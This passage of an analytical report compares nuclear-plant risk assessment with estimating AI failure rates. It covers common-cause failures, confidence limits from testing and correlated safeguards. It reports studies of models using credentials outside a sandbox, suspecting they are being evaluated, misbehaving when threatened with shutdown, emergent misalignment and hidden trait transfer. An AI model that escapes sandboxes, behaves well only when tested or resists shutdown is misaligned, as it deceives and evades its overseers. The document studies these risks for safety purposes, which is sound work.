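| Two diesels | 0.04% | 0.14% |
| Three diesels | 0.0008% | 0.10% |
| Two diesels and a gas turbine | 0.0028% | 0.0095% |

The gas turbine would be about ten times as effective as the third diesel, even though it is much less reliable. An analyst who ignored shared causes would choose the diesel instead. The Fermi 2 plant in Michigan had a gas turbine, and Taylor listed it among the features that reduced the risk of a station blackout.

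The NRC keeps a database of common-cause failures, which analysts use to estimate the fraction of failures that share a cause. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) summarises estimates that use data through 2020. Common-cause failures are much rarer than single failures, and someone has to decide whether two faults found a week apart had the same cause.

### Weak spots in the reactor data

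Testing provides little data on events that almost never happen. Ma and colleagues give no counts of valve and pump ruptures. Their rupture rates come from an older report and are a fixed fraction of the rate for small leaks: 2 percent for internal leaks and 7 percent for external ones. The upper end of the uncertainty range for ruptures is almost 19 times the middle estimate, compared with 1.4 times for a generator start.

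Ma also had no data on how long crews take to repair a generator in an emergency, and instead used data from ordinary breakdowns, half of which lasted more than about 15 hours. Crews might finish sooner during a blackout because they work faster, or later because a storm keeps them away.

Estimates of human error depend even more on judgement. Lochbaum described an NRC-commissioned study of the used-fuel pool at Susquehanna. The analysts assumed that workers would act as soon as the water reached 125°F (52°C). Lochbaum and another engineer pointed out that the workers had no instruments for measuring the temperature, but the NRC kept the assumption. Lochbaum thought the assumption made an accident look at least 10 times less likely than it was.

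The analysts generally left out design errors, although the NRC had thousands on record. The campaign group Public Citizen counted more than 500 design problems found at American plants between October 1996 and May 1999, many of which had existed since the plants opened. Routine tests can miss such errors. For example, a generator may start at every monthly test and still have a cooling system too small for a long emergency.

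Most analysts also assumed that equipment fails at a constant rate, although old parts eventually wear out. In 1986, a pipe that had worn thin burst at a plant in Virginia and killed four workers. Regularly counting failures can correct the constant-rate assumption for machines that staff test often, such as generators, which they start every month, but pipes have no comparable test. Ma found that generators' failures to start became rarer over the ten years to 2022.

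For earthquakes, analysts have to combine geology with expert opinion, because no plant has a long enough record of the strongest shocks. An NRC presentation still lists recommendations from 1997 on how to use experts for this purpose. They mainly advise representing the range of informed views without forcing the experts to agree. The total core damage frequency therefore combines well-measured rates with estimates that rely partly on judgment.

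### What AI test results can support

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials and its model never does the dangerous thing. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In general, when no trial fails, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

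The same limit applies to reactor equipment. Ma and colleagues found no failures of the turbine bypass valve in 2,367 attempts, which showed only that its failure probability was probably below 0.08 percent. A plant seldom uses that valve, but an AI model may receive 100,000 dangerous requests a year, so a failure rate just below 1 in 1,000 would mean almost 100 failures a year. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, the developer would need 3 million trials without a failure.

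A computer can run 3,000 trials, but they may not be independent. If they were 100 repetitions of 30 scenarios, and the model always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the developer would have 30 independent results, enough to conclude only that the model fails in fewer than about 1 in 10 scenarios of that kind.

The rate also changes with each version of the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reported results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. By comparison, Ma's yearly estimates for generators stayed within a factor of about five over 25 years, and chance explains part of that variation.

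This makes it hard to use an older model's record as a prior. If an analyst had 100 results for each model and weighted them equally, the combined rate would be about 21 percent, which is badly wrong for both. Old results are still useful for choosing which scenarios to repeat, but they should have little weight in the new estimate.

A model may also recognise the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it, and suspicion may not change how a model behaves. If it does, the average test result can be very misleading.

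Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and behaves well in all of them. In the other 40 runs, it breaks the rules four times. The overall rate is 0.4 percent, but the rate when the model suspects nothing is 10 percent. With only 40 such runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 24 percent. The developer should report both rates, although the scenarios that raise no suspicion may also differ in other ways.

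Plant staff can also make a generator look more reliable than it is, for instance by servicing it just before a test. Ma could check for this by comparing test results with performance in real emergencies. An AI developer could compare test results with logs of ordinary use, but would first have to find the failures in those logs.

### Attackers and overlapping safeguards

Unlike a storm that cuts a plant's power, an attacker can study the defences, try one method after another and keep whichever works. Suppose testers try 100 ways of getting past a model's safeguards and two succeed. The success rate is 2 percent, but an attacker working through the same list in random order would find a working method after about 34 attempts on average. The attacker could then use it every time and share it with others.

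For deliberate misuse, the effort needed to find the first working method is more informative than the average success rate. The UK AI Security Institute already records how many hours its testers need to find one. That figure can become useless as soon as somebody publishes the method.

Touzet and colleagues found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect dependencies between the steps, which can matter as much as the estimates.

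Suppose a developer's filter misses 1 percent of harmful requests, and a separate monitor also misses 1 percent. If the misses are independent, about 100 out of a million harmful requests will get past both. But the developer may have built both safeguards on similar models trained on similar data. If half of each safeguard's misses have a shared cause and fall on the same requests, about 5,000 will get through.

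AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's database of common-cause failures, but they can collect their own data quickly. A developer can put 10,000 harmful requests through both safeguards in an afternoon and count how many get past both, whereas a plant operator may wait years for two generators to fail together. If the safeguards' misses were independent, about one request would get past both. Fifty would indicate a serious common weakness, at least for the kinds of request in the test.

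The comparison of the gas turbine and the third diesel also suggests that a cruder safeguard of a different kind, such as an identity check, might help more against such a weakness than a third filter built on the same model.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI misuse

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors for broad bands instead of exact probabilities, and give them reference scales with examples so that different people understand each band the same way. The scales help, but each rating still depends on the assessor's judgement.

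On the project's website, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists this subjectivity as a limitation of the framework. It also lists three others: assessments may soon be out of date, they may miss risks nobody foresaw, and the examples may narrow assessors' thinking. The last is a drawback of the reference scales, since an example that helps two assessors agree may also lead both to the same mistake.

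Barrett, Murray and colleagues, many of them at SaferAI, made a more specific attempt in their December 2025 paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of cyberattacks and divided each attack into steps from a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. They then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm they do.

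The estimates came partly from a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see the group's reasoning and then revise their answers. The experts had to judge what a model's score on two hacking benchmarks would mean for a real attack. The team also asked language models to act as experts. It combined the answers with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from the range for each step and calculates the result. The results indicated that AI would make attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though for different reasons in different models.

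The simulation reflects only the uncertainty that the experts expressed. If they all overestimate how much a benchmark score matters, all of its thousands of runs will contain the same error. Agreement among simulated experts is even weaker evidence, because they may have learned the same errors from the same data. Touzet and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the cyberattack models, list establishing a validated link between laboratory scores and real-world risk as a task for future research.

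For its July 2025 paper *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year. The median rose to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and was 0.4 percent with that capability but also strong safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

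Nobody can check the 0.3 percent against a record of such epidemics. The fivefold increase and the effect of the safeguards are more useful, because they show what the experts thought would change the risk. Forecasts like these can also become outdated quickly. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but a test in 2025 indicated that OpenAI's o3 already had.

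A median can also hide how much the experts disagreed. Suppose one expert puts the yearly probability of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 200, but their geometric mean, which treats ratios equally, is about 1 in 3,200. The choice of average alone changes the result by a factor of 16, so a study should also publish the individual answers.

### Frequent failures and useful comparisons

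Developers do have excellent data on some failures. Suppose a filter receives a million prohibited requests a week and lets 1 in 10,000 through. It would fail about 100 times a week. By comparison, all the emergency generators in Ma and colleagues' data combined failed to start only 136 times in 15 years. If a new version of the filter doubled the failure rate, the developer could know within days.

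The developer would know, however, only if somebody recognised the failures. A reviewer who picked requests at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one that the filter had wrongly let through. The developer could use an automated monitor instead, but the monitor might miss the same requests as the filter. A regulator could ask for the number of failures, the number of requests, the model version and an estimate of how many failures the monitor misses.

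Frequent failures also come mostly from ordinary users. In the power-grid example, Developer A expected about six capable groups a year to try to use its model for an attack. It can learn little about how those six would behave from millions of careless requests. Reactor analysts have a similar problem because they can count losses of outside power but almost never see one lead to core damage. They measure the early steps and model the rest. AI developers can do the same, provided they say which steps they measured.

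A study can also find weak points without any probabilities. The analyst lists the smallest combinations of failures that would lead to the end state. If a single failure is on the list, such as a software fault that switches off both the filter and the monitor, the developer should fix it even if nobody knows how often it would happen. But the list includes only failures the analyst thinks of, and a whole category can go unexamined, as design errors did in reactor studies.

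Risk estimates become useful when a developer has several weaknesses and can't fix them all at once. Rough estimates are often enough, because many of the uncertain steps cancel out when comparing fixes. Suppose Developer A can either introduce identity checks that would halve the number of capable groups using its model, or improve its filters so that the chance of useful help falls from 0.15 to 0.05. The checks would cut the risk by half and the filters by two-thirds. If these estimates are about right, the filters are the better choice however well power companies protect their networks.

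A regulator could not use those rough numbers to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Developer A's 90 percent range ran from 3 blackouts in 100,000 years to 4 in 1,000 years. If the law set a limit of 1 in 1,000 years, the study could not show whether the company had met it.

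## Shared designs: when one study informs another

Four manufacturers designed nearly all the reactors that the 1988 letter covered, so engineers could often reuse part of one plant's analysis at another. AI models from different companies also have a lot in common, but it is harder to tell in advance which findings will carry over.

### What reactor owners could settle together

Companies with the same make of reactor formed owners' groups, which pay for joint analyses and write guidelines for all their members. In 1996, Taylor reported that the group for boiling-water reactors had sent the NRC its approach to managing severe accidents, with guidelines for changing emergency procedures. Each company still had to fit the guidelines to its own equipment and staff.

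The NRC also tried to settle some questions for a whole class of plants. Its research suggested that a core melt could severely strain one early type of containment, the Mark I, so the NRC then examined all five main types. It asked Mark I owners to install the strong vent pipe whose value was later judged so differently at FitzPatrick and Millstone. For three other types, the NRC found no improvement that suited every plant, so it asked owners to consider possible improvements in their IPEs.

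A plant's class was a useful starting point but could mislead. According to Camp and colleagues, most reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering had coolant pump seals that the industry thought less likely to leak, which tended to lower their estimated risk from blackouts. Yet at least one plant of each make reported a significant risk from leaking seals.

### Direct containment heating: from two plants to 41

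The best example of a shared answer concerns direct containment heating, which can occur when the core melts while the reactor is still at high pressure. If the bottom of the reactor vessel then breaks, escaping steam sprays molten fuel into the containment building. The fuel heats the air and hydrogen may burn, which could raise the pressure enough to break the building.

A 1981 study of the Zion plant was the first to consider direct containment heating explicitly. Experts still understood it so poorly in 1988 that the NRC did not require operators to analyse it at length in their individual plant examinations (IPEs), as Thadani (2000) recalled in *Completion of Research to Address Direct Containment Heating Issue*. The NRC paid for the research instead. Two national laboratories sprayed melt into scale models of containments, the largest at one-sixth of full size. Small rooms between the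 reactor and the main dome trapped most of the debris, and the debris met only a small part of the escaping steam, so most of the debris's heat never reached the dome.

Researchers first applied these results to Zion and to Surry, in Virginia, and found that the pressure would not come close to breaking either containment. Pilch, Allen and Klamerus (1996), in *Resolution of the Direct Containment Heating Issue for All Westinghouse Plants*, then extended the method to 41 Westinghouse plants, without simply assuming that the other plants were like Zion or Surry.

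| What affects the result | How the researchers handled it |
|---|---|
| Amount of molten fuel | Grouped plants by the number of cooling loops, which indicates the size of the core: Zion's estimates for four loops, Surry's for three, and new ones for two |
| Shape of the cavity under the reactor | Checked drawings of all 41 plants; only the two South Texas reactors resembled neither Zion nor Surry |
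| Rooms that trap debris | Sorted the plants into four groups and asked owners of two-loop plants for more details |
| Strength of the containment | Used each plant's own estimate, taken from its IPE |

The physics had to be the same at every plant, and the layouts had to be similar enough for the experiments to apply. The strength of the containment building could vary as long as somebody had estimated it. Suppose an accident produces a pressure of 4 bar 90 percent of the time and 6 bar the other 10 percent. A containment that never fails at 4 bar and fails 5 percent of the time at 6 bar has a failure probability of 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 percent. In the same accident, a weaker containment that also never fails at 4 bar but fails 30 percent of the time at 6 bar has a failure probability of 3 percent.

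Expert reviewers had worried that the earlier work neglected differences between plants. The researchers had toured Zion and Surry and had complete drawings of both, but for most other plants they relied on documents and did not ask the owners to check the data. They therefore passed a plant in this first screening only if its chance of containment failure after a core melt was below 1 percent, although the NRC would accept 10 percent. All 41 plants passed, even though the calculation assumed that the reactor would still be at high pressure when the vessel broke. At Surry, the chance of the reactor still being at high pressure at that point in a blackout was only about 8 percent if nobody intervened and power stayed off.

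### Where the shared answer stopped

The result did not cover other makes of reactor, which the NRC studied separately. Thadani reported that two plants with such reactors, Calvert Cliffs and Maine Yankee, had failure probabilities of 15 and 21 percent after a high-pressure melt. These fell to about 2 percent once the analysts allowed for the chance that a hot pipe would burst first and release the pressure.

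It did not even cover every Westinghouse plant. The NRC had to treat ten plants separately because their containments were smaller and weaker and relied on beds of ice to condense steam. Electric igniters burn off hydrogen in these buildings before it can build up, but they do not work in a blackout. Thadani found that burning hydrogen was a bigger threat there than the spray of molten fuel. The chance of early containment failure was about 14 percent at the McGuire plant and between 0.4 and 6 percent at the others. McGuire's was higher because blackouts were relatively more likely there, so differences in electricity supply led to different risks at plants with the same type of containment.

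The 1 percent figure also assumes that the core has already melted. If two plants both have a 1 percent chance of containment failure once the core melts, but one has core damage 50 times in a million years and the other 500 times, the second will release radioactive material ten times as often. Much of that difference can come from the plants' support systems.

### What AI developers' systems share

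Most leading language models share a basic design, the transformer architecture, and learn from much of the same public text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that these similarities help explain why GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. These figures overstate the similarity because every forecaster's error on a question depends on the same outcome. If one forecaster always said 40 percent and another always said 60, their errors would be perfectly correlated.

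*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. The study compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so a fair baseline would be above 33 percent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that such conclusions can change greatly with the baseline and the models chosen.

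A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A regulator could ask the companies whether the models had a common origin, but outside researchers can only guess.

AI companies' secrecy about their models is the best argument against treating those models as members of known classes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scorecard of AI companies' openness, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, lists Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, whereas the NRC's researchers could look at drawings of all 41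 plants.

The EU's Code of Practice already lets a developer skip an outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, judged by test scores and features such as architecture. But a developer typically has the necessary information only about its own models, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the most likely exception. Companies that build on the same open-weight model fully share a design, at least until they retrain it. They may still add different filters and account checks, which correspond to the support systems that made similar reactors so different.

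### Whether failures and fixes carry over

Models with similar architectures can behave differently, so researchers run the same tests on several models. In 2025, one team found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both of their training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, so size might define a useful class of models, but two models are too few to rely on.

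In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could have very different mixtures of the eight kinds.

Test scenarios carry over from one developer to another better than their results. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five developers in 35 simulated office jobs. In each, the model discovered a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to respond improperly. Models from almost every family misbehaved in some scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. The scenarios were therefore useful for most developers, but nobody could have predicted Claude's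 result from Gemini's.

Flaws might also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small "teacher" models a preference for a particular animal and trained "student" models on sequences of numbers the teachers had produced. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in a comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, the figures were 14 percent and 2.5 points.

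In an earlier experiment with larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no such transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families. Hidden traits therefore seem to pass much more easily between closely related models. A developer that distils a competitor's model should still check for inherited flaws, since ordinary text can carry much more than numbers can.

Fixes fall into two groups. Some researchers move a component from one model to another, which generally works best between relatives:

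- *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable safety module for models with compatible architectures.
- *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) moved an internal "safety direction" between two Qwen models, which was possible only because their internal dimensions matched. The smaller model became safer with the larger one's direction than with its own.
- *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) cites methods that translate such directions between models with different internals, so the barrier is not absolute.

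Others share a procedure and repeat it on each model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures in small models from five developers. For all ten, the chosen method still helped when the researchers applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that stopping training early avoided emergent misalignment in five of the seven cases where it had appeared, while keeping at least 90 percent of the skill the model was meant to learn. They write that this remedy works across all four model families they tested, but the seven cases came from only three, because the fourth never developed the problem. The last safe point varied from step 8 of 40 to step 36. A developer could borrow the method but would have to find its own stopping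 point, much as the containment researchers needed the strength of each building.

Side effects vary too. *ALTSTEER* (2026) tested a method for replacing flat refusals with safe, helpful answers. On a Mistral model, the method clearly improved answers in one safety test, barely improved them in another, and noticeably lowered the model's mathematics score.

### One flaw in every copy

Systems that share a design also share its defects. In December 2021 the French operator EDF found cracks in safety pipes at its Civaux plant and shut all four reactors of that type. Copies of an AI model are identical, whereas reactors of one type differ in age, maintenance and staff, so an input that makes one copy fail will usually make the others fail too.

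Suppose 50 power companies use AI agents in their control rooms, and each company has a 2 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one company fails each year. If they use different models with unrelated flaws, ten or more will fail in the same year only about once in 20 million years. But if they all use the same model, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that somebody triggers a flaw in every copy, all 50 will fail together about once in 50 years. The average is still one failure a year, but the grid could probably survive a single failure much more easily than 50 at once.

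A shared flaw would also make a good safety record weaker evidence of safety. After ten years, the 50 companies would have 500 company-years of experience. If their flaws were unrelated and each company had a 2 percent chance of failure per year, the chance of no failures would be about 1 in 24,000 (0.98⁵⁰⁰), so a clean record would be strong evidence that the true rate was below 2 percent. If they all shared one flaw, the chance would be 82 percent (0.98¹⁰), and a clean record would show very little, because the analyst would have only ten years of evidence about that flaw rather than 500. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with an AI model that has run safely for a million customers, by counting each customer as separate evidence.

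Most real cases would fall between these extremes, because companies give their agents different tools and permissions. Using different models helps only partly, since their errors are correlated too. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20 percent got none. If all 20 had used the same ranking, 75 percent would have got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, so not every shared rejection was an error.

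Copies of an AI model are easier to repair than reactors that share a design. EDF had to replace pipes reactor by reactor, while an AI developer can update every copy it hosts within hours, though not the copies that people have downloaded. A regulator could ask each developer how many power companies, hospitals and banks depend on a single version of its model, and how they would manage if that version had to be switched off.

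### What developers could pool

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the closest thing AI developers have to an owners' group. Developers could share some parts of a risk study through such a body or through the regulator.

| Part of the study | Could developers pool it? | What each would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios, including how well the targets defend themselves | Yes | Estimate how often its own model would help |
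| Types of safeguard and the ways they fail | Yes, with attack details kept confidential | Test its own version |
| Evaluation methods and training fixes | Yes | Repeat them on its own model and check for side effects |
| Test results for an open-weight model | Only among companies using the same unmodified version | Assess its own filters, tools and users |
| Failure rates and capability scores | No | Measure them for each version |
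| Total risk | No | Combine its own results with the shared values |

The containment researchers made up for weaker data with a tenfold safety margin, but the same margin would be too small for AI failure rates. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, the attack rates of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, two models from the same developer, differed by a factor of 200.
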